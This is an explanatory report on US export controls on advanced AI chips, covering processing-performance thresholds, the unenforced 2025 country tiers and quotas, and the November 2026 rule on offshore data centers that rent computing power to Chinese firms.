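# US AI Export Controls: Symbol or Constraint, and the Pressure on Other Countries to Choose Between American and Chinese AI

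## What the controls are, and what "symbolic" and "practical" mean

United States export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are federal rules that limit who outside the country can obtain advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, issued the first broad set, aimed at China, in October 2022. Later versions covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, and then data centers and buyers in third countries, meaning those other than the United States and China. The stated purpose, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance, without undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade.

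Some analysts think the controls deny China computing power it cannot easily replace. Others think the controls are too leaky to do that and serve mainly as a signal to other governments about whose technology to use. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how AI chips are made and how the rules work.

### Why AI depends on a few companies' chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training by repeatedly running data through the model. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying grids of numbers, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for graphics and gaming, does many of these multiplications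 at once, so it handles the work far more efficiently than an ordinary processor.

Better chips alone do not meet the growing demand for computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needs of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months, but they find that the speed of Nvidia's top data-center GPUs, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, doubled about every 17 months. Developers make up much of the difference by buying more chips, so a limit on their number could matter. The US government uses similar reasoning. In a Federal Register rule (2025), BIS says advanced chips are necessary for frontier AI because of the processing power it needs.

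Very few companies supply these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the most widely used ones, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap without threatening its dominance. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's chips, partly on processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. The main Chinese alternative is the Ascend line from Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company. Within China, Huawei relies on one manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits and so uses older ones that print a layer in several passes.

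An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that HBM accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. At the time, Huawei bought its HBM from the same three firms, mostly Samsung.

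### How American law reaches chips made abroad

Much of this production happens in Taiwan and South Korea, where American law would not normally apply. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, the United States can apply its export law to products that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, even if those products contain no American parts and never pass through American territory.

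In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, on the ground that TSMC's factories relied heavily on American machines. BIS can restrict HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix on the same basis. The rule applies so broadly because, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. An older, narrower principle depends on how much American content a product contains. A missile built abroad around an American rocket engine stays under American control if the American share is large enough, usually 25 percent of the value.

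In December 2024 BIS extended the rule again, to chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS judged that this could conceivably cover every such machine made by any company in the world. But BIS does not expect Chinese firms inside China to obey. Its leverage is over American companies and companies in allied countries, which risk serious penalties. BIS also exempted exports from countries that adopt equivalent controls of their own, such as Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel had not, so they remained under the American rule.

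### Licences, lists and the arithmetic of a chip

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or company, or for a particular use. Most of what the press calls a "ban" is a licence requirement plus a stated policy for reviewing applications. BIS may presume approval, decide case by case, or presume denial, as it does for advanced HBM for China. Officials can therefore loosen a control without repealing it. In August 2025, for example, BIS approved sales to China of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a study by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

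Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on where the chip is going and on who owns the buyer. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a legal briefing, counts about 40 countries for which advanced GPUs required a licence before November 2026. Sales to companies headquartered in China required one anywhere in the world.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which no one may send controlled goods without a licence. Because the list names particular organisations, companies can avoid it by reorganising. Huawei, which is on the list, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium tied to the Chinese government in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed buying from and working with American suppliers. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends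 heavily on sellers to check their own customers.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak arithmetic power. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number the chip multiplies. BIS takes the highest result across number formats and ignores gains from skipping zeros in the data.

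Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold of 4,800. A chip reaches that threshold with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs a licence if it has 5.92 or more TPP per square millimetre of silicon. This second test makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones.

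BIS adopted these thresholds after Nvidia had designed chips to fall below the earlier ones. The 2022 rule covered the A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower connections between chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

TPP also lets mixed stocks of hardware be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. BIS's November 2026 threshold for offshore data centers, 12 million TPP, works out to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a press estimate of about 750. H100-equivalents don't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at many tasks. When BIS opened a path for H200-class sales to China in January 2026, it required TPP below 21,000 and also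 capped memory bandwidth, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a summary of the rule by the data-center contractor Introl.

### The layers of an AI ecosystem

Chips are one layer of an AI ecosystem, the set of chips, cloud services, models, software and standards that work together and come mainly from one country's firms. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to export the whole "AI technology stack" to countries that join what it called America's AI alliance. *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy and Export*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025, described American firms as ahead in every main layer, with Nvidia leading in chips, OpenAI and Anthropic in models, and companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. It placed Alibaba and Huawei close behind, especially in models.

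A choice at one layer affects the others. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software tools, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting or adapting their code. But a country can also combine American and Chinese layers, for example by running a Chinese open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in a data center with American GPUs. Export controls act mostly on the hardware layer, so a government may choose chips from one country and models from the other.

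### Eight changes in four years

BIS has alternately tightened and loosened the controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, never took practical effect. The law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main start date, that it would not enforce it. Chinese buyers gained little from this. BIS guidance (2026) confirms that companies headquartered in China still need licences wherever they operate, because that requirement predates the Diffusion Rule.

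In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended licensing requirements to two of Anthropic's AI models, a step that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The newest measure, the Remote Access Rule, covers data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls despite the reversals.

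| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | New TPP thresholds that cover chips Nvidia had modified for China | BIS |
| December 2024 | Controls on advanced HBM for all of China; wider foreign direct product rule | CSIS |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sorts countries into three tiers | CFR |
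| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Reed Smith |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review opens the way to H200 sales to China | Introl |
| June 2026 | Licence order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, lifted the same month | Mondaq |
| November 2026 | Remote Access Rule takes effect; BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

### Practical and symbolic effects

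The practical effects of a control come from denying goods. For example, BIS refuses a licence, so a Chinese laboratory cannot get chips and trains a smaller model or trains the same model later. The symbolic effects come from the message the control sends. A government or company reads a rule as a statement about whom Washington trusts and changes its plans, whether or not anyone has lost a chip. Either kind of effect can be large or small. A rule's message can shift billions of dollars in orders, while a refused licence may change very little if the buyer finds the chips elsewhere.

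The AI Diffusion Rule was almost purely symbolic. BIS never enforced it, so its tiers denied no country any chips. Yet when BIS abandoned the rule, it said in a statement quoted by the research firm Kharon that the rule had "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by giving them second-tier status. The statement is weak evidence of how much harm the rule did, because a new administration had an incentive to criticise its predecessor's policy, but any such harm could only have come from the message the rule sent.

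A single measure can be both practical and symbolic. The December 2024 package cut China off from advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a practical effect if the restriction holds. The package also sent South Korea a message by exempting countries with matching equipment controls. Officials told CSIS that they meant the exemption as an incentive for Seoul to join the arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands.

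"Practical effect" is still too loose to test. It breaks down into three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Whether the controls reduce China's computing power depends on how much it has compared with how much it would have had without them, counting smuggled chips, rented capacity and domestic production as well as legal purchases. The answer may change over time. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics argue the controls push China to build its own industry. If so, a shortage now could lead to a stronger rival later. But in 2014, well before the 2022 controls, China set out to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so not all of its later effort is a response to them.

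*Do the controls weaken Chinese models?* Less computing power does not necessarily lead to worse models. Developers can find more efficient methods or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A shortage may also force developers to run fewer experiments or limit their capacity to serve users, even while the best Chinese models stay close to the American ones.

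*Do the controls change what third countries buy and join?* The evidence would be chip orders, cloud contracts, and membership in American or Chinese initiatives. Practical and symbolic effects are hardest to separate on this question, because both can lead to the same purchase orders. If a country turns to Huawei because BIS has refused it licences for Nvidia chips, the effect is practical. If it turns to Huawei while Nvidia chips are still arriving, because it fears that a later administration will cut them off, the effect is symbolic.

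## How the 2025 country tiers rationed chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Until then, sellers had needed a licence to ship top AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo and, since 2023, to a further group mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the requirement to every country, then exempted some buyers and set quotas for the rest, according to where they were based. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS abandoned the rule before then.

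### Who was in each tier

Analysts call BIS's three country groups tiers. Tier one held the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said these allies' governments had taken steps to keep chips from reaching adversaries, and that their firms could be expected to use advanced AI in the common interest. Buyers based in tier one needed no licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies based elsewhere, or rent those companies enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

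Tier three consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS already presumed it would deny export licenses for these buyers, and it kept that policy.

Every other country was in tier two. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from early 2025, notes that this grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. Tier two also included 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. CSIS suspected that when Washington drew up the list, it unofficially favoured partners whose export enforcement closely matched its own.

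The rule assigned each company the tier of its ultimate parent's country, wherever the company operated. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo. The carmaker is from Sweden, a tier-one country, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it, so the rule would have treated Volvo as Chinese.

### The quota for a tier-two country

Any buyer outside tier three could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The seller had to ship directly to the owner, not through a distributor, and send BIS the owner's written certification. BIS counted a corporate parent and its subsidiaries as one buyer.

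Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. This quota covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences would generally last a year, which made it harder to reserve part of the quota without using it. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted toward the quota. Small orders were also excluded, because BIS added up only licensed chips.

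BIS could as much as double a country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP, if its government gave Washington security assurances. The regulations' list of countries that had done so was blank on publication, and it was still blank in the July 2025 copy of the regulations in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

India's cap was 790 million units of total processing power. An H100 counts for 15,800, so the cap allowed 50,000 of them, which CSIS priced at roughly $1.25 billion. CSIS converts the same cap into about 22,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200 chips or 13,200 of its later GB300s. These quantities all have the same total processing power, so the cap, which CSIS describes as shrinking over time, would have tightened only relative to the ever larger clusters that companies were building elsewhere, while India's total stayed fixed until the end of 2027.

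Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, had announced a data-center campus in Jamnagar, Gujarat, with a planned capacity of 3 gigawatts. Nvidia sells its GB300s in racks of 72, and CSIS puts the power draw of a rack of the preceding model at up to 130 kilowatts. At that rate, India's entire three-year cap would fill about 183 racks and draw some 24 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the campus's planned capacity. Cooling and ordinary servers would also use some of the 3 gigawatts, but allowing for them does not change that share much.

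The cap looks far less strict when compared with the computing needed to train a single model. CSIS says the aim was to keep tier-two countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it equates with models trained on 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, 50,000 chips would perform that many in about 23 days. At a third of peak speed, they would need about 70 days. By this arithmetic, a tier-two government that gathered its country's whole allotment in one place could have trained such a model. BIS was counting on the frontier to advance beyond that level.

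### Companies that could exceed the cap

The national cap applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted. A company that met the agency's security conditions could become a "validated end user", and its chips then no longer counted toward any country's total.

Companies from any country outside tier three could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. BIS set a ceiling for each company in each country, rising from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. The final ceiling for one validated company was more than six times the cap shared by all the unvalidated buyers in its country, and several companies could qualify in the same country. BIS set the ceilings to run about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need.

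Companies based in tier one could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers in any country outside tier three under a single authorisation. Their limits were shares of their own computing power:

- at most 25 percent could be outside tier one;
- at most 7 percent could be in any one country outside tier one;
- for American companies, at most 50 percent could be outside the United States.

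The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, estimated that the 7 percent allowance would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. For example, a cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times what all of India's unvalidated buyers could obtain under licence. The allowance would grow as the company added computing capacity.

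| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer outside tier three | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 a year |
| Country cap | Unvalidated buyers in one tier-two country, together | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | About 50,000 |
| Raised country cap | The same buyers, after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | About 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, then 320,000 |
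| Universal validated end user | A company based in tier one | 25 percent outside tier one, 7 percent in any one country there | Depends on the company's size |

With national status, Reliance could have installed about 84,400 GB300s at Jamnagar by 2027, drawing roughly 150 megawatts, or 5 percent of the campus's planned power. To use more of the campus, it would have needed American or other tier-one cloud companies as tenants. CSIS expected many tier-two operators to need such tenants. These operators borrow heavily to build, and they earn nothing from an empty hall while they wait for a licence.

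BIS's vetting was demanding, with 19 conditions that included a ban on windows in server areas and a requirement for either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Applicants had to show that their supply chains no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese and other tier-three companies. Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested doing this by timing signals between the data center and nearby secure servers.

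The text was less clear about what the applicant's government had to do. Under one passage, BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before granting national status. Another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility and lets BIS revoke a company's status if either government withdraws. If the second passage applies, a company that passed every inspection could still lose the authorisation for its chips because of a dispute between the governments.

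### The control on model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights does not need the thousands of chips used to train it, so BIS controlled weights too. It required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. By default, it would deny licences for recipients based outside tier one. Companies from tier one could store controlled weights in tier-two countries without a licence if they met the cybersecurity and staff-vetting rules, which BIS deferred until January 2026. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American export law.

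BIS exempted open-weight models and tied the threshold for closed models to them. If developers published a stronger open model, any less capable closed model would become exempt too, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. BIS also did not restrict access to models over the internet, so a tier-two company could pay to use the best American models without holding a copy.

### Why limit the whole world's supply

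Chips smuggled into China are first sold to buyers elsewhere. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, but its small staff could not check every buyer and resale. Controls on one region also tended to move smuggling to another. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* a week before the May 2025 deadline. The paper notes that BIS restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly over diversion to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia.

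Setting quotas for every country at once would prevent smugglers from moving to countries without them. CSIS interprets the rule as an attempt to shrink the surplus of chips in circulation rather than track each one, and to steer large purchases toward a few companies that BIS could audit.

BIS also preferred standard quotas to individual licences because American officials could not negotiate separately with every company and country. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, Carnegie, 2025) traces the rule to the case of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that obtained Nvidia chips only after months of talks. G42 agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft, and American officials liked the result.

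The surplus argument had weak points. Roughly 150 countries were in tier two, and 50,000 H100s for each would have allowed some 7.5 million, so the caps would have mattered only in the few countries building large data centers. Under the small-order exception, thirty unrelated shell companies each buying 1,700 H100s in one year could have matched a country's entire three-year cap without a licence. Carnegie proposed cutting the exception to about 300 H100s, then doubling it annually for three years. The quotas were also meant to limit both smuggling and the training of leading models, but BIS sized the company ceilings by the number of chips needed to train a leading model, which has no particular connection to the number smugglers can divert.

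### The arguments of early 2025

Nvidia and the software and cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Winter-Levy found some of this opposition self-serving, since both companies would lose sales or have to change their plans. But the companies also argued on strategic grounds that quotas and paperwork would lead most of the world to buy from Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent instead.

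Biden officials replied that China had few chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for use in China. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis projections that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's leading Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States alone, most of them faster than Huawei's. This was a good answer for 2025 but a weaker one for a quota that ran through 2027 and was meant to shape data centers that last much longer. Both CSIS and Winter-Levy warned that the American advantage could erode.

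The treatment of allies drew wider criticism. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their placement "bitterly", and thought countries such as India and the Gulf states would comply in public while looking for ways to depend less on Washington. Defenders answered that few countries had plans large enough to reach the cap, and Carnegie noted that most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips. CSIS was unpersuaded, arguing that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is different from forbidding it to try.

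BIS could have met this objection by amending the list. Carnegie supported tiers in principle but wanted to move the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland into tier one, and to give India a higher cap. It also wanted to show countries how they could move up. BIS had offered them larger quotas in return for assurances but had never mentioned promotion to tier one.

Some tier-two countries stood to gain. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for any controlled chip since 2023, and the rule would have given them the small-order exception and a quota with presumed approval. CSIS thought the Emirates, which had already negotiated terms with Washington, would welcome the clarity. The rule would have hurt countries such as Malaysia and India, where buyers had been importing freely.

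Supporters of the rule came close to conceding critics' point about the 7 percent limit. CSIS judged that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed it. Carnegie proposed dropping the 7 percent limit because the 25 percent limit and the security conditions already served the same purpose.

A week after the rule appeared, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that raised a harder objection to answer. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, credits R1 with dramatically lowering the barrier to spreading AI around the world. The quotas were based on the premise that the best models need the largest clusters. If developers could get similar results with far less computing power, a cap on chips would protect much less. CSIS replied that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800s and that China still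 lacked the computing power to run models for large numbers of users.

R1 exposed another problem with the weights control. Because BIS exempted open models, developers in tier-two countries had a reason to publish their weights or build on a published Chinese model. CSIS thought China might become the main supplier of open models as a result. But it thought the effect would be limited, because most tier-two developers would have to rent the computing power to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cloud company could not be sure in advance that they would publish the weights.

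The rule also had American supporters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with it. Winter-Levy called much of the concept sound, but doubted that it would work without competent management and faster US permits for power and construction.

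### How BIS dropped the rule

The Council on Foreign Relations observed on the day of publication that carrying out the measures would depend on the Trump administration's support. CSIS thought it more likely than not that Trump would keep and expand them, since the quotas would give him something to bargain with. That forecast was wrong, and by 8 May Carnegie was reporting that officials intended to repeal the rule. Carnegie said they could return to a simpler set of tiers, restrict sales even to allies, repeal the rule without replacing it, or negotiate country by country. It warned that negotiating with each country would overwhelm the Commerce and State Departments, given how long the G42 deal alone had taken.

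On 13 May BIS announced that its enforcement officials would not apply the requirements due to start on 15 May. It also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, the month the Remote Access Rule took effect. Until then the tier-one list stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and the idea of country tiers kept coming up. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that in early 2026 the Commerce Department had to deny that it was reviving them.

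### What an unenforced rule could still change

The rule's documented effects are diplomatic and political. India and Israel complained about being left out of tier one, according to Carnegie, and American companies lobbied against the rule for months.

The larger effects described in early 2025 were forecasts that assumed the rule would be enforced. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysia's data-center capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 for 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 of them. A proposed 4,750-megawatt campus in Brazil was also at stake. CSIS thought Australia, a tier-one country with about 3,000 megawatts planned, would pick up much of the displaced demand. Winter-Levy expected companies to build more in the United States. These estimates rest on plans companies announced before the rule, so they do not show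 that anyone moved a project because of it.

Buyers may have brought orders forward to avoid needing a licence. Until 15 May, a buyer in India or Malaysia could still import chips without one, and shipments already on their way by then had until 16 June to arrive. It was unclear whether these early purchases would count towards the national cap. The rule's introduction says BIS would count exports from January, but the regulation itself counts only licensed chips, and these buyers did not yet need licences. A jump in imports between January and May 2025 would fit a rush to avoid licensing, but it would also fit the rapid growth in demand for Nvidia's chips and buyers' fear of new tariffs, so trade figures alone could not show whether the rule caused it.

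Siting decisions made because of the rule might have outlasted it. A company that chose Australia over Malaysia in February 2025 and signed for land and power would have had little reason to change its plans in May. Identifying such cases would require company records or investors' testimony that named the rule as the reason.

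## How the November 2026 rule treats offshore data centers and five named countries

BIS replaced the country tiers in November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce them. It released the new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (the Remote Access Rule), on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data center outside the United States if they know that it rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

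According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### What renting made possible

The older controls on selling chips to Chinese companies did not clearly cover chip rentals. A cloud customer sends data and programs over the internet to chips in someone else's building and receives the results, so no chip changes hands. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power this way was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

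A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), demand then moved from China to its neighbors, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the most advanced American chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but a company could get the same computing power without that risk through what looked like a lawful contract.

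### When a data center's tenants trigger the licence

Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The rented chips total about 15.8 million TPP, above the rule's threshold of 12 million, so the seller needs a licence for chips going to the data center. If the company planned to rent the developer only 700, or about 11.1 million TPP, the new data-center control would not apply.

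A tenant counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered. The same test applies to Macau and to the other arms-embargoed countries that made up tier three in 2025. Sellers must also ask about indirect ownership and control, which BIS says will stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that this seems to widen the test from who owns a company to who controls it.

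BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of three connected buildings. Chips rented to a customer from an unrestricted country can also count if that customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

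However, the threshold applies to data centers, not to a Chinese developer's total rentals worldwide. According to the law firms' summaries, a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. Connecting the sites for one large training run would probably make them linked, but the developer could run separate experiments or answer users' questions without connecting them. In such cases, BIS can notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence.

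The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. According to the National Law Review article, the rule does not apply to a Chinese company renting from an American facility, however many chips it uses.

### How much training 12 million TPP allows

By the National Law Review article's count, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but only 334 B200s or four racks of GB300s.

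At peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. If the cluster averages a third of its peak speed, then over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

758 × 989 × 10¹² × ⅓ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The cluster would need almost five years to match that, and nearly 13 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that BIS used in 2025 as the threshold for the most advanced models.

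The threshold looks less strict when compared with the training of DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, not counting earlier experiments. It used H800s, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s supplies 1.8 million chip-hours in 100 days, so it would finish the run in about five months. A Chinese developer staying just under the threshold at one site could still train a model that was impressive two years ago, but could not come near the size of today's largest runs.

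For a data-center business, 12 million TPP is very little. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* reports that Clifford Kurz, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, equated it to roughly one megawatt of contracted power and said most data centers would come under the rule. Four racks of newer GB300 hardware reach the threshold while drawing only about half a megawatt. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each. In May 2025, BIS guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, so the new threshold is about a tenth as high.

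WilmerHale also compares the threshold with the 2025 small-order exception, which was more than twice as large. The comparison is loose because the exception limited how many chips any buyer could import in a year, while the threshold limits how much Chinese tenants can use. A data center without such tenants can grow to any size without triggering the threshold.

### What sellers and operators have to check

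The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, but export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. BIS expects a seller to collect evidence of how the data center screens its customers, including who owns and controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A server maker in Taiwan or Texas therefore has to investigate the data center's customers, with which it has no contract.

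The duties continue after delivery. If an operator buys chips for a Japanese bank, loses the bank as a customer two years later, and wants to offer the space to a Chinese developer, it must first get a licence. The rule treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. Sellers must warn buyers of this when they deliver chips without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). American companies that run data centers abroad have the same obligation. A manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building controlled chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

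BIS made one exclusion, for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The system must have no other function, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition does not cover anything designed or used to generate new content. A company that used the same chips to rank videos by day and train a chatbot by night would lose the exclusion.

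### The deadline for existing contracts

Many data centers already had Chinese tenants when the rule appeared. As late as May 2026, BIS had told genuine operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". The new rule gives operators whose Chinese tenants use significant computing power 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and said it would consider each request individually, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive.

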